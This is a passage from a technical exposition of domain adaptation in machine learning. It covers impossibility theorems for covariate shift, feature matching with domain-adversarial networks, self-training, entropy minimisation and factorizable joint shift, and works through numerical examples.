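The distance between source and target inputs is large in Examples 7 and 8, but Ben-David and colleagues' Example 6 shows that adaptation can also fail when the distance is small, even under covariate shift. Twelve points lie at equal intervals along a line, numbered from 0 to 11. The target inputs are the six even-numbered points, all labelled 1, and the source inputs are the six odd-numbered points, all labelled 0. H is again the class of thresholds.

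Two thresholds disagree on the points between their cutoffs. Since even and odd points alternate, any such stretch contains at most one more point from one distribution than from the other. The largest difference in probability is therefore 1/6, and D is 1/3. The smallest sum of source and target errors, λ, is 5/6. A threshold with its cutoff just above the first target point achieves this sum, because it labels every source point correctly and five of the six target points incorrectly.

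The paper gives the distance as ξ and the joint error as 1 − ξ, where ξ is the gap between neighbouring points, equal to 2/23 in the six-point version. By the paper's own definitions, the values for that version should be 1/3 and 5/6. The mistake does not affect the argument, because with k points in each distribution the distance is D = 2/k and the joint error is λ = 1 − 1/k. Adding points therefore brings the distance arbitrarily close to 0 and the joint error arbitrarily close to 1.

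A threshold with no source errors gets at least five of the six target points wrong, and labelling every point 0 gets all six wrong. Covariate shift holds only because no input occurs in both distributions, so no input has conflicting labels. If the target labels were all 0 instead, the inputs would be the same and covariate shift would still hold, but labelling every point 0 would make no errors and λ would be 0 instead of 5/6.

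Making H richer does not remove the problem. If H contained every possible classifier, one of them would label the odd points 0 and the even points 1, and λ would be 0. But two classifiers in H could disagree on all the even points and none of the odd ones, which would raise D/2 from 1/6 to 1, so the sum of D/2 and λ would still be 1.

### The two impossibility theorems

The theorems apply to every learner, not just the particular ones in the examples. Theorem 1 concerns covariate shift with a small joint error, λ. It applies to thresholds, straight-line classifiers through the origin and other classes that contain a suitable nested family of regions. For any positive bound on λ, however small, there are a labelled source distribution and a distribution of target inputs on which every learner can fail. Whatever the learner and sample sizes, some labelling of the target satisfies covariate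 shift, keeps λ below the bound, and gives the learner a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

Theorem 2 gives the same result for covariate shift combined with a small distance. It applies to any class whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs, which includes every class with a finite VC dimension when there are infinitely many inputs. Both theorems fix the source and the target inputs before the sample sizes, so collecting more data of the same kind does not help.

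Both proofs use the earlier argument about two targets with opposite labels, where a classifier's errors on the two sum to 1. For any samples, the learner's error is at least 1/2 on one of the targets, so on at least one target its error is that high with probability at least 1/2 over the samples. The proofs then only require two opposite targets that both meet the theorem's conditions.

The two versions of Example 6 suffice for Theorem 2, given enough points to make the distance small. For Theorem 1, Ben-David and colleagues combine their examples by keeping the source from Examples 7 and 8 below 0.9 and replacing the evenly spread inputs above 0.9 with alternating points. The source gets the odd points, labelled 1, and the target gets the even points, labelled either all 1 or all 0. Covariate shift now holds for both targets because they share no inputs with the source. λ is still 0.2 for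 one target and 0.1 for the other, and narrowing the target range reduces both.

Ben-David and colleagues conclude that a small distance and a small λ are each necessary, and that covariate shift cannot replace either. Both conditions are necessary to guarantee that adaptation will work, but it can work without a small distance, as weighting does in Example 7, where D/2 is 0.9. The theorems show that covariate shift and only one of the other two conditions are not enough for a guarantee.

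The theorems carry over to joint shift because covariate shift is a special case of it. A learner with a guarantee for all joint shifts with a small distance would also have one for all covariate shifts with a small distance, which contradicts Theorem 2. Likewise, a guarantee for all joint shifts with a small λ would contradict Theorem 1.

The proofs use source and target distributions with no inputs in common. Ben-David and colleagues argue that this isn't essential, because one can give every target point a very small probability in the source without changing what the examples show. However, this gives a weaker result, because under covariate shift, enough source labels will then eventually reveal the target labels for any one pair of distributions. No single sample size works for every pair, since one can still make the target points so rare that a source sample of any fixed size will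 probably miss them. Under joint shift, overlap does not make the target labels identifiable in general, because Examples 7 and 8 already have overlap and even infinite samples cannot separate them.

### How much data overlap still requires

Overlap and covariate shift together make the target labels identifiable, but the learner may still need an enormous amount of data. To measure overlap, Ben-David uses the weight ratio C, the smallest ratio of source to target probability at any input that can occur in the target. If C is 1/2, no target input is more than twice as common in the target as in the source. When covariate shift also holds and each input has a definite label,

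target error ≤ source error / C

With C = 1/2, a classifier that is wrong on 1% of the source is wrong on at most 2% of the target. So if H contains a perfect source classifier, the learner can find a good target classifier without target data. The bound is much less useful when some source error is unavoidable. In Example 7, C is 0.1 and the best threshold has a source error of 0.1, so the bound allows a target error of 100%, which is what occurs.

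Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, consider a learner who knows a simple class with a perfect classifier for the target but not necessarily for the source. They assume covariate shift as well. Ben-David's slides give their lower bound for a finite set of N possible inputs: there is a class with a VC dimension of 1 for which no learner can succeed on every problem with C ≥ 1/2 if the total number of source and target examples is below

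√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) N)

for any ε and δ that sum to less than 1/2. Black-and-white images of 8 by 8 pixels have 2⁶⁴ possible values. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the learner would need at least 3.3 billion examples.

A construction shows where the square root comes from. A random half of the N inputs is labelled 1 and the other half 0. The source covers all the inputs evenly, while the target covers only one of the halves, so every target label is the same. The class contains just two classifiers, "always 0" and "always 1", and one of them is perfect on the target. To find out which, the learner needs a target input that also appears in the labelled source sample. Such an overlap is unlikely until the samples contain roughly √N inputs, for the same reason that a group of only 23 people has about an even chance of including two who share a birthday. Here λ is 1/2, and the distance for this class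 is zero because its two classifiers disagree on every input.

Covariate shift constrains labels only for inputs that occur in both source and target. Ben-David and colleagues note that when there are far more possible inputs than examples, the two samples will probably have no input in common, and then any pattern of labels in them is consistent with covariate shift. Two photographs, for example, are almost never identical pixel by pixel, so using the label of one for another requires assuming also that similar inputs have the same label. According to *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023), guarantees under covariate shift require either overlap or a labelling function of known parametric form.

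Ben-David and Urner show that, in some settings, samples made up mostly of unlabelled target inputs are enough to nearly match the lower bound, while the number of source labels falls to what ordinary learning requires for a class of that VC dimension. Urner's 2013 thesis, *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*, describes the method as a form of reweighting. The construction with two halves shows why so few source labels can be enough. If the target sample is large enough to include most of the target's inputs, a handful of labelled source inputs will probably include one that belongs to the target, and its label settles the question.

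Other results assume probabilistic Lipschitzness, which means that the boundaries between classes run through regions with few inputs. If covariate shift and a positive weight ratio also hold, a learner can give each target input the label of its nearest source example. In Ben-David's slides, one term in a bound on this method's error is proportional to m^(−1/(d+1)), where m is the number of source labels and d is the number of measurements per input. With nine measurements, halving that term takes 1,024 times as many labels.

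Nearest-neighbour labelling uses no target data for training, but unlabelled target inputs are needed if the final classifier must be fast or easy to interpret. Several simple classifiers may do equally well on the source but make mistakes on different inputs, and the target inputs show which of those mistakes matter for the target. The learner can label the target inputs by nearest neighbour and then fit the simple classifier to them.

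All of these methods infer an input's target label from its source label or that of a nearby input. In Example 8, nearly all target inputs have nearest source neighbours with the wrong label, so nearest-neighbour labelling has a target error of essentially 100%, even with overlap and no matter how many source examples there are.

### Are the bad cases rare?

A theorem about every possible learner has to allow for some strange targets, such as alternating points with opposite labels, which few people expect to encounter. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that domain adaptation clearly works in practice. In *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) argue that worst-case analysis gives too much weight to cases that are hard but rare, so they replace the worst case with an average.

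Their model starts with a probability distribution π over triples, each consisting of a source input distribution, a target input distribution and a labelling function. Nature draws a triple from π and then draws the labelled source sample and the unlabelled target sample. The learner knows π but not which triple Nature drew. The learner's overall risk is its target error averaged over both the triples and the samples.

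The best learner in this model is simple to describe. It uses the samples to update π, works out the probability of each label at each target input, and outputs the most probable one. Given the samples, its expected error is

1 − (average over target inputs of the highest label probability)

No other learner has a lower expected error, since no other choice of label is more likely to be right at any input.

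Dong and colleagues also define posterior target label uncertainty, U, as the average entropy of these label probabilities over the target inputs. Entropy is 0 when the label is certain and, with two labels, 1 bit when they are equally likely. For two labels, they prove that every learner's expected error, given the samples, is at least U²/4 plus the square of the best learner's expected error. For k > 2 labels, the lower bound is (U − 1)/log₂(k − 1), which is positive only when U exceeds 1 bit.

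One of their examples places the inputs on a circle. A straight line through the centre separates the two classes, and every direction of the line is equally likely. The source inputs cover the lower-right quarter of the circle. Two possible targets are the upper-left quarter and the upper-right quarter.

The upper-left quarter lies opposite the source. Any line through the centre separates opposite points, so each target label is the reverse of the label at the opposite source point. With unlimited data, the best learner makes no errors. The distance D is also zero for this class of lines, even though the two quarters are as far apart as possible on the circle.

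The upper-right quarter is next to the source but harder to label. Half the time, the line passes through the source quarter, and the labels change there, which reveals its direction. The rest of the time, all source labels are the same and the line passes through the target quarter, with every position equally likely. The best guess is then the middle of the quarter, which gives an average error of 25%. The average error over both cases is 12.5%.

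In the harder half of the cases, U is 0.72 bits (Dong and colleagues report 0.5, using natural logarithms). The lower bound is then 0.13 + 0.06, or about 19%, reasonably close to the true 25%. If the line lies at the edge of the target quarter, guessing the middle gives an error of 50%. This worst case is four times the overall average error, which supports the complaint about worst-case analysis, at least if all directions are equally likely.

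Unlabelled target inputs can also reveal the boundary in this model, if π links them to the boundary. In another of Dong and colleagues' examples, the boundary always passes through the midpoint of the target inputs. The best learner makes no errors even though source and target do not overlap, because it can locate the boundary from the target inputs and learn from the source labels which label belongs on each side.

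These results depend on knowing π, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners often cannot specify it precisely. Dong and colleagues also assume covariate shift throughout, since each triple has one labelling function for both source and target. That assumption excludes Example 8.

Giving source and target separate labelling functions extends the model to joint shift. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 90% to Example 7 and 10% to Example 8. The two examples produce the same data with the same probability, so no amount of this data changes those figures. Under these probabilities, the best learner labels every target input 1 and has an expected error of 10%. Someone who started with 10% and 90% would label every target input 0 and also expect an error of 10%. At most one of them has realistic odds, and no one can tell which from the source data and target inputs.

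## Why do unsupervised adaptation methods go wrong?

People who adapt a neural network to new data choose an objective they can compute from source labels and target inputs, and rarely write down how likely each possible target is. They train the network until the objective is low and expect the target error to be low too. One common objective falls as source and target features become more alike. Others fall as the network's predictions become more confident or get closer to its earlier predictions. All of these objectives can reach their minimum while the target error is high.

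### How feature matching works

A neural network turns its input into intermediate numbers, called features, and computes its prediction from them. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), train three parts together:

- The feature extractor g turns an input x into features z = g(x).
- The label classifier h predicts the label from z.
- The domain discriminator estimates from z the probability that the input came from the target.

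Only source examples have labels, so only they train the label classifier. Both datasets train the discriminator, since everyone knows which dataset each input came from. The combined objective is

E = (label loss on the source) − α × (domain loss on source and target)

where α sets how much the matching counts. (The paper writes λ for α, but λ stands for the joint error here.) Training adjusts the extractor and the label classifier to lower E, and the discriminator to raise it. Because the domain loss has a minus sign, the discriminator gets better at separating the two datasets, while the extractor moves towards features that make them harder to separate.

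The usual implementation puts a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the discriminator. This layer passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient from the discriminator by −α on the way back. A single gradient descent step then trains the discriminator to lower the domain loss and the extractor to raise it.

If even the best discriminator is right only half the time, the features have the same distribution in source and target, which makes them an invariant representation. Ganin and colleagues estimate the distance between source and target features as 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the discriminator's error rate. The estimate is 2 if the discriminator separates the datasets perfectly and 0 if it does no better than guessing.

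Ganin and colleagues justify the method with the bound that limits target error in terms of source error, distance and joint error (λ). Training lowers the first two terms, but the objective has no term for λ, which they acknowledge must also be low. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, point out that λ may rise during training. Any classifier that works from the features is also a classifier of the original inputs, so restricting the choice to such classifiers cannot increase the distance or reduce λ.

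### Different class proportions force errors

Suppose that 50% of the source inputs and 90% of the target inputs are positive, and that training has matched the features perfectly. The label classifier receives only the features, so it predicts "positive" equally often in both datasets. Call this share r. If the true share of positives is π, a classifier that predicts "positive" for a share r must be wrong on at least |r − π| of the inputs. Therefore

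source error + target error ≥ |r − 0.5| + |0.9 − r| ≥ 0.4

If the classifier makes no source errors, r is 0.5, so it labels 50 out of 100 target inputs negative. Only 10 are truly negative, so at least 40 of those predictions are wrong. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Winston and colleagues, 2019) proves more generally that, with perfect matching and no source errors, the target error is at least the difference between the source and target shares of positives.

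The target error can be exactly 40% if the extractor can treat source and target inputs differently, for instance because the source images are black and white and the target images are in colour. The extractor can then place four-ninths of the positive target images among the source negatives and place all the other images correctly.

Under label shift, exactly matching the source and target feature distributions does even more harm. Suppose positives make up 50% of the source and 90% of the target. Let a and b be the probabilities of some feature value among positives and negatives, which are the same in both domains. Matching requires 0.5a + 0.5b = 0.9a + 0.1b, so a must equal b. If this holds for every feature value, the features contain no information about the class. The best remaining classifier labels everything positive, with an error of 50% on the source and 10% on the target. Without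 adaptation, a classifier that was perfect on the source would also have been perfect on the target.

In practice α is finite, so training usually produces only an approximate match. If the share of positive predictions differs by at most t between source and target, the two errors still sum to at least 0.4 − t.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a different lower bound based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence. To calculate this divergence, one averages two distributions, takes the entropy of the average, and subtracts the mean of the two original entropies. With logarithms to base 2, the result lies between 0 and 1. Write J_y for the divergence between the source and target class proportions and J_z for the divergence between the feature distributions. If J_y is at least J_z, then

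source error + target error ≥ ½ (√J_y − √J_z)²

For proportions of 50% and 90%, the average is 70%, which has an entropy of 0.881 bits. The original entropies are 1 and 0.469 bits, with a mean of 0.734, so J_y is 0.147. With perfect matching J_z is 0, and the bound is 0.073, or about 7%. (Natural logarithms would give about 5%.)

This bound is much weaker than the 40% bound from counting predictions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is never larger than the difference between the two shares of positives, and for small differences it shrinks roughly with the square. The difference here is 0.4 and the divergence is 0.147. The last step of the proof then allows for equal source and target errors, which halves the bound again. If the target had 70% positives instead of 90%, the counting bound would fall to 20% and the Jensen-Shannon bound to 1.5%.

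The Jensen-Shannon version has a practical connection to training because, with equally many source and target inputs, an ideal discriminator's average loss is 1 − J_z bits. Both bounds apply to any feature extractor, including one from a large pretrained model. Zhao and colleagues also show that separate extractors for source and target do not avoid the problem.

In one experiment, domain-adversarial networks were trained on four pairs of handwritten-digit and house-number datasets whose class proportions differ. On all four pairs, target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually fell, even as source accuracy kept improving. This is what one would expect if matching the source and target feature distributions eventually does harm, but the datasets also differ in appearance, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the class proportions.

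Johansson and colleagues isolated the effect of class proportions by using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as both source and target, and removing more and more digit classes from the target. A classifier trained only on the source should do well in this setting, because every kind of target image also occurs in the source. But a domain-adversarial network did steadily worse as the difference in class proportions grew.

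They then kept the network's features and fitted a new classifier to them using target labels. This classifier performed almost as well as a network trained entirely on labelled target data. So the features still separated the target classes, but the original classifier, trained on source labels, had given some of those classes the wrong labels.

### Features can match with the classes swapped

Equal class proportions do not prevent such mix-ups. In an example from Johansson and colleagues, the inputs are points in a square centred on the origin. The source inputs fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and the target inputs fill the other two. In both datasets, points in the upper half are positive and those in the lower half are negative. The extractor may keep either the horizontal or the vertical coordinate.

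Whichever coordinate the method keeps, its values are spread evenly from −1 to 1 in both source and target, so the features match perfectly. A classifier that uses the vertical coordinate can be right on every point in both domains. One that uses the horizontal coordinate can also make no errors on the source, where the positive points are all on the left, but in the target the positive points are all on the right.

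| Coordinate kept | Source error | Distance between features | λ | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Horizontal | 0% | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The objective is at its minimum in both rows, so it does not favor the first. (The printed example gives the wrong sign for the rule on the horizontal coordinate and attributes the failure to the vertical coordinate.) A matched feature even determines the label perfectly in both datasets, which might seem enough to guarantee success.

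The original inputs satisfy covariate shift because the same rule labels them in both source and target. But after the extractor discards the vertical coordinate, each remaining feature value has opposite labels in the two domains. When several inputs share a feature value, the probability of a label given that value depends on how common each input is, which can differ between domains. Feature matching can therefore turn a covariate shift into a joint shift.

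Zhao and colleagues constructed a similar example on a line. The source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and are positive above −0.5. The target inputs lie between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1.5. The interval from −0.5 to 1.5 therefore contains all the positives and none of the negatives. An extractor that adds 1 to each source input and subtracts 1 from each target input spreads both datasets evenly between 0 and 1, but it puts the source positives in the upper half and the target positives in the lower half. The source and target error rates of any classifier that uses these features then sum to 1.

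An extractor that replaced each target input x with 2 − x would match the features equally well and put both sets of positives in the upper half. Choosing between the two extractors requires target labels. The Jensen-Shannon bound is zero here because the classes are equally common in source and target, so it can't be used to detect a wrong choice either.

### Asking for a looser match

Wu, Winston and colleagues replace exact matching with a weaker requirement, that no feature value be more than 1 + β times as common in the target as in the source. The source features must still cover the target features, but the two distributions can differ. If the share of positives rises from 50% in the source to 90% in the target, positives become 1.8 times as common, so β = 0.8 is enough to allow a classifier with no errors on either dataset.

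One training method from Wu, Winston and colleagues sorts each batch of source examples by how much their features resemble target features, then computes the distance using only the most similar 1/(1 + β) of the batch. With β = 0.8, this keeps about 56 of every 100 source examples. If those are all 50 positives and 6 of the negatives, about 90% are positive, as in the target. The researchers say that doing this batch by batch has no rigorous justification but worked well in their experiments.

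Practitioners still have to choose β without target labels. If β is too small, the method forces errors, as exact matching does. If β is large, the guarantee is weak for the same reason as with a small weight ratio C. The target error can be up to 1 + β times the source error, even if each feature value has the same label in both datasets.

Looser matching can also swap classes. The horizontal coordinate in the square satisfies the requirement even with β = 0. Wu, Winston and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, this problem affects every domain-adversarial method in the literature. They rule it out by assuming that the target inputs form connected clusters, each of which has a single label and overlaps with the source inputs. In their example, the source contains small and medium-sized cats and dogs, and the target contains medium-sized and large ones.

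Suppose also that the extractor is continuous and leaves a gap between the features of source cats and source dogs. Since the source features cover the target features, no target features fall in the gap. The target cats form a connected cluster, and a continuous function can't map a connected cluster to both sides of a gap without mapping part of it into the gap. All the target cats therefore land on the same side. That is the cat side, because the medium-sized cats among them also occur in the source.

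This argument assumes that the same labeling rule applies to source and target inputs. If the labels of the shared inputs change, as they can under a joint shift, the whole cluster could get the wrong label.

### Matching within each class

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, by Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), keeps the idea of matching but changes what should match. A representation z = g(x) satisfies generalized label shift if

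p(z|y) = q(z|y) for every label y

Ordinary label shift requires the inputs within each class to have the same distribution in source and target. Here the inputs may look quite different, as long as the extractor finds features that have the same distribution within each class in both. For example, a digit's outline might be similar in two datasets that differ in stroke width and background. The class proportions may also change.

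If the condition holds, a classifier that uses these features has the same error rate within each class in source and target. Its target error is therefore at most its highest source error rate on any class. A constant feature also satisfies the condition but cannot distinguish the classes, so the bound is useful only when the source error is low in every class.

Under generalized label shift, weighting each source example by w(y) = q(y)/p(y) gives the source features the same distribution as the target features. In the example with 50% positives in the source and 90% in the target, the weights are 1.8 for positives and 0.2 for negatives. The weighted source then has 90% positives, so matching the feature distributions perfectly no longer forces any errors.

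The algorithm estimates these weights while it trains the network:

1. Start with a weight of 1 for every class.
2. Train for one pass through the data, using the current weights for the source examples in the domain loss. In the label loss, give each class the same total weight.
3. During this pass, record the source confusion matrix and the average prediction on the target.
4. Find the non-negative class weights that best explain the average target prediction, given the confusion matrix.
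5. Average the new weights with the old ones, and return to step 2.

Steps 3 and 4 apply the confusion-matrix method for label shift to features that are still changing.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues added the weights to the domain-adversarial network and tested it on 21 tasks from four groups of image datasets. The weights raised average target accuracy by 1.2 to 2.7 percentage points, depending on the group. The researchers then made the source and target class proportions differ more by keeping only 30% of the source examples from half of the classes, which increased the gains to roughly 6 to 9 points. On the hardest of these altered groups, the unweighted network was only half a point more accurate than a network without adaptation.

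A comparison on the altered digit tasks supports the explanation based on class proportions. The unweighted network had an accuracy of 83.2%. Using the true class weights in the domain loss alone raised it to 94.4%, while using weights in the label loss alone raised it only to 84.5%. So most of the lost accuracy came from matching datasets with different class proportions.

The reported accuracies are the best reached at any point in training, as measured with target labels. Tachet des Combes and colleagues chose this measure to be fair to the unweighted network, whose accuracy falls as training continues. But a practitioner without target labels could not tell when to stop training, so the results do not show what accuracy to expect in practice.

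The algorithm also cannot check whether generalized label shift holds. Matching the weighted features is necessary for it but not sufficient. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that matching is sufficient if the feature space divides into regions that each contain all the source and target examples of one class. Source labels can confirm this only for the source examples, so checking it for the target examples requires target labels.

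In the square example, if the algorithm uses the horizontal coordinate as its feature, every target prediction is wrong even though everything the algorithm can measure is ideal. The source error is zero, the source and target features match, and the algorithm correctly estimates a weight of 1 for each class.

The estimated weights can also be wrong. Suppose the true share of target positives is 90%, but the extractor has matched the unweighted features perfectly by placing 40% of the target inputs on the wrong side. The classifier then calls 50% of the target inputs positive. Since it makes no source errors, the equations in step 4 give weights of 1, and further iterations don't change them. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that the weights are stable once the features match and the source error is zero, but note that stable weights may still be wrong. On the altered digit tasks, the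 estimates moved steadily towards the true weights but did not quite reach them.

### Training on the network's own predictions

Self-training adapts a classifier without using a discriminator. It starts with a classifier fitted to the source data and uses its predictions on the target inputs, called pseudo-labels, as if they were true labels. The practitioner refits the classifier on the pseudo-labelled target inputs, with or without the source data, and repeats the labelling and refitting until the pseudo-labels stop changing. Many versions use only the classifier's most confident predictions.

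A small example shows how self-training can help or harm. In the source, half of the patients are healthy, with blood readings spread evenly from 0 to 9. The other half are ill and all have a reading of 12. The classifier assigns each patient to the group whose average reading is closer. The averages are 4.5 and 12, so the cutoff is 8.25. Self-training then recalculates the averages from the target patients, using their pseudo-labels.

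In one possible target, a new instrument adds 2 to every reading, and the share of patients who are ill is still half. In another, the instrument is the same but only 10% of the patients are ill.

| Rounds of self-training | Error with readings raised by 2 | Error with 10% ill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.3% | 7.5% |
| 1 | 10.8% | 16.6% |
| 2 | 8.8% | 23.6% |
| 3 | 8.0% | 28.1% |
| Eventually | 7.3% | 34.4% |

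If only the instrument changes, the cutoff of 8.25 is too low, and self-training moves it up towards the gap between the two groups. If only the share of ill patients falls, the original cutoff labels 7.5 healthy patients out of every 100 patients as ill, along with the 10 who really are ill. The healthy patients' lower readings pull the average of the group labelled ill down from 12 to about 10.6. The cutoff then falls to 7.3, more healthy patients are mislabelled, and the average falls again, until the error reaches 34.4%. If both changes happen together, the error starts at 27.5% and also ends at 34.4%.

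Using only confident predictions does not necessarily stop this. If the practitioner ignores every patient within one unit of the cutoff, the error when 10% of patients are ill still climbs to 32%, although more slowly. A more flexible classifier could reproduce its pseudo-labels exactly, which would keep the error at 7.5%, but it would also learn nothing from them in the case of the new instrument.

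The second target is a pure label shift, so the confusion-matrix method would have recovered the correct share of 10%. Self-training ignores the source error rates that this method relies on. It also doesn't use target labels, so if all the labels in the first target were reversed, it would take exactly the same steps, and the error would rise from 84.7% to 92.7%. A pretrained network may start with fewer wrong pseudo-labels, but we still need a reason to believe its first predictions are mostly right.

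### Making predictions more confident

Test-time adaptation changes a trained network while it is in use, often without access to the source data. A common method, entropy minimisation, slightly adjusts some of the network's parameters on each batch of target inputs to lower the average entropy of its predictions. In Tent (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2021), these parameters are the scales and offsets in the layers that normalise the features.

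Entropy minimisation, applied to a single prediction, pushes a probability of 60% up and one of 40% down, whatever the true label is. It is therefore a gradual form of self-training. It can help if the classifier is already right about most inputs and the boundary between classes should run through a region with few inputs. But the entropy is also zero if the network gives every input the same label with complete confidence.

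The rapid test, with its 70% of positive results in the target, shows how this can happen. Suppose that the program may change only one number, b, which it adds to the log-odds of illness for every patient. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of illness divided by the probability of health.)

At the start, b is 0 and the predicted risks of 80% and 20% both have an entropy of 0.72 bits. Raising b makes the predictions after positive tests more certain and those after negative tests less certain. There are more positive tests, so the average entropy falls and gradient descent keeps raising b. Once the predicted risk after a negative test passes 50%, raising b makes both predictions more certain, so the predicted risks approach 100% for everyone and the entropy approaches zero.

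The doctor would treat every patient, which helps under label shift but does harm under covariate shift. The program takes the same steps in both cases. If only 30% of the tests had been positive, b would have fallen instead, and the doctor would have treated no one.

To prevent such a collapse, practitioners can add a term that penalises giving most inputs the same label. But this requires an assumption about the target's class proportions. If the term forces the predictions to be half positive and half negative when 90% of the target inputs are positive, the error is again at least 40%.

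## Which assumptions make a joint shift correctable?

Feature matching and self-training depend on assumptions about the target that do not appear in their objectives. Another approach starts with an explicit assumption that lets both p(y|x) and p(x|y) change but leaves only a few numbers unknown. Given overlap, any such assumption is a restriction on the importance weight w(x, y) = q(x, y)/p(x, y). This weight depends only on x under covariate shift, only on y under label shift, and on both under a joint shift.

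Unlabelled target inputs supply one condition at every input x:

Σ w(x, y) p(y|x) = q(x)/p(x)

where the sum runs over the classes. Labelled source data give p(y|x), and the two sets of inputs give the ratio on the right. If only one weight of the permitted form satisfies the condition at every input, the target is identified.

### One factor for the input and one for the label

He, Yang and Wang (2021), in *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift*, assume that the weight is a product:

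w(x, y) = u(x) v(y)

Their example is a model that predicts people's health from their wealth. The source data come from a hospital, whose patients are richer and less healthy than the population in which the model will be used. The factor u corrects for wealth, and v corrects for health. Covariate shift is the special case in which v is constant, and label shift is the case in which u is constant.

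At any given input, u(x) is the same for every class and cancels, so q(y|x) is proportional to v(y) p(y|x). In the rapid test, the shift therefore multiplies the odds of illness by r = v(ill)/v(healthy), whatever the test result. The source odds are 4 after a positive test and 1/4 after a negative one, so the target odds are 4r and r/4.

| r | Risk after a positive test | Risk after a negative test | Share of people ill |
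|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 11.1% | 50% |
| 1 (covariate shift) | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| 2 | 88.9% | 33.3% | 72.2% |
| 4 | 94.1% | 50% | 80.9% |
| 5 (label shift) | 95.2% | 55.6% | 83.3% |
| 10 | 97.6% | 71.4% | 89.7% |

In all six rows, 70% of tests are positive. Any r can produce this 70% with a suitable choice of u(positive) and u(negative), so the target inputs give no information about r. The doctor's decision about people who test negative changes at r = 4, which is between the r values of the two standard corrections.

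In 2026, Tasche proved in a general setting that every factorizable shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. For example, suppose an outbreak raises the share of ill people from a half to two-thirds, while the test's error rates stay the same. After this label shift, 60% of people test positive, and the risk of illness is 88.9% after a positive test and 33.3% after a negative one. Doctors then refer people to a clinic based only on their test results, so that 70% of the clinic's patients are positive. This covariate shift leaves both risks unchanged but raises the share of ill patients to 72.2%.

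Selection can also produce such a shift in one step, if a person's chance of entering the sample is the product of one factor that depends only on the test result and another that depends only on illness. This product form fails when the test result and illness interact, for instance if doctors refer people with a positive test only when they also look ill. It also fails for the new strain that the test detects less often. There the odds of illness rose by a factor of 1.8 for people who tested positive and 4.3 for people who tested negative, so no single r describes the change.

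The assumption still removes most of the unknowns. With m input values and k classes, a general joint shift leaves m(k − 1) unknowns, and a factorizable shift leaves k − 1, however many inputs there are. If the input determines the label, as in most pictures of digits, even these k − 1 don't matter, because the odds are zero or infinite and multiplying them by r changes nothing. He and colleagues prove that a factorizable shift reduces to generalized label shift in such tasks, so their assumption adds something beyond generalized label shift only when the label is uncertain given the input.

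### Estimating the two factors

Joint importance aligning, the method of He and colleagues, learns both factors together. Its objective for unlabelled targets reaches its minimum whenever the weighted source inputs have the same distribution as the target inputs, and many pairs of factors achieve this, as the table shows. He and colleagues point out that training may converge to u(x) = q(x)/p(x) and a constant v, which is covariate shift. Tasche concluded in 2022 that factorizable joint shift is not fully identifiable without target labels or further assumptions, and he advised caution in using the method.

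To discourage the covariate-shift solution, He and colleagues divide the inputs into a limited number of regions and give u one value in each. Within a region, the shift is then a label shift, so differences in q(x)/p(x) between inputs there can help determine v. With only two possible inputs, as in the rapid test, one region would have to contain both to provide such a difference. That would make u constant everywhere, which is the label-shift assumption again.

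Their only experiment uses artificial data on wealth and health. They scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood on the target, which is lower when the predicted distributions of health are better. A model trained on the source scored 0.765, four methods based on other assumptions scored between 0.771 and 0.773, and joint importance aligning scored 0.626. A model trained on target labels scored 0.600. But the researchers had generated the shift with one value of u for the rich and another for the poor, which is the form that their restriction favors. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a shift of this form, but not how often real shifts have it.

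Tasche considers a different restriction, that the covariate step's factor u must average 1 over the inputs in each class. Then v(y) equals q(y)/p(y), and the EM algorithm for label shift can estimate it. If label shift alone cannot reproduce the target inputs, a covariate step may account for the remaining difference. The corrected p(y|x) is the same as under label shift, so the covariate step can improve the fit to the inputs but doesn't change the predictions. In the rapid test, r = 5 is the only solution under this restriction.

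Even under label shift, the target inputs may not determine the label distribution when there are more possible labels than input values. Tasche gives an example with two input values and a real-valued label. He ran EM from three starting guesses, and each run reproduced the required 40% share of the first input value to within about 0.01 percentage points. The three estimated label distributions were visibly different, and the inputs provided no basis for choosing among them.

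### When the class proportions are known

A factorizable shift becomes correctable if someone knows the share of each class in the target. Tasche suggests that such figures may come from central banks or national statistical offices. Suppose that a health ministry announces the share of ill people, π. In the rapid test, r must satisfy

π = 0.7 · 4r/(1 + 4r) + 0.3 · r/(4 + r)

The right-hand side rises steadily from 0 to 1 as r grows, so there is exactly one solution. Tasche proves that this holds for any two-class problem in which the inputs carry some information about the label but no input determines it with certainty.

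If the ministry announces that 50% are still ill, r is 0.5 and treating only people who test positive is 73.3% accurate. Without the factorizable assumption, the accuracy could be anywhere between 20% and 80% given the same announcement. The doctor may not need an exact figure for π, since treating only people who test positive is the best rule for any π between 36.8% and 80.9%. Near the upper limit, however, a small error in π matters, because the risk after a negative test rises from 50% to 55.6% as π rises from 80.9% to 83.3%.

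For larger tables, a practitioner can rescale the source probabilities to match the target distribution of the inputs, then that of the classes, and repeat. This procedure, called iterative proportional fitting, converges to a single solution for a finite table without zeros. Tasche proposes the same iteration for general labels but does not prove that it converges in that case.

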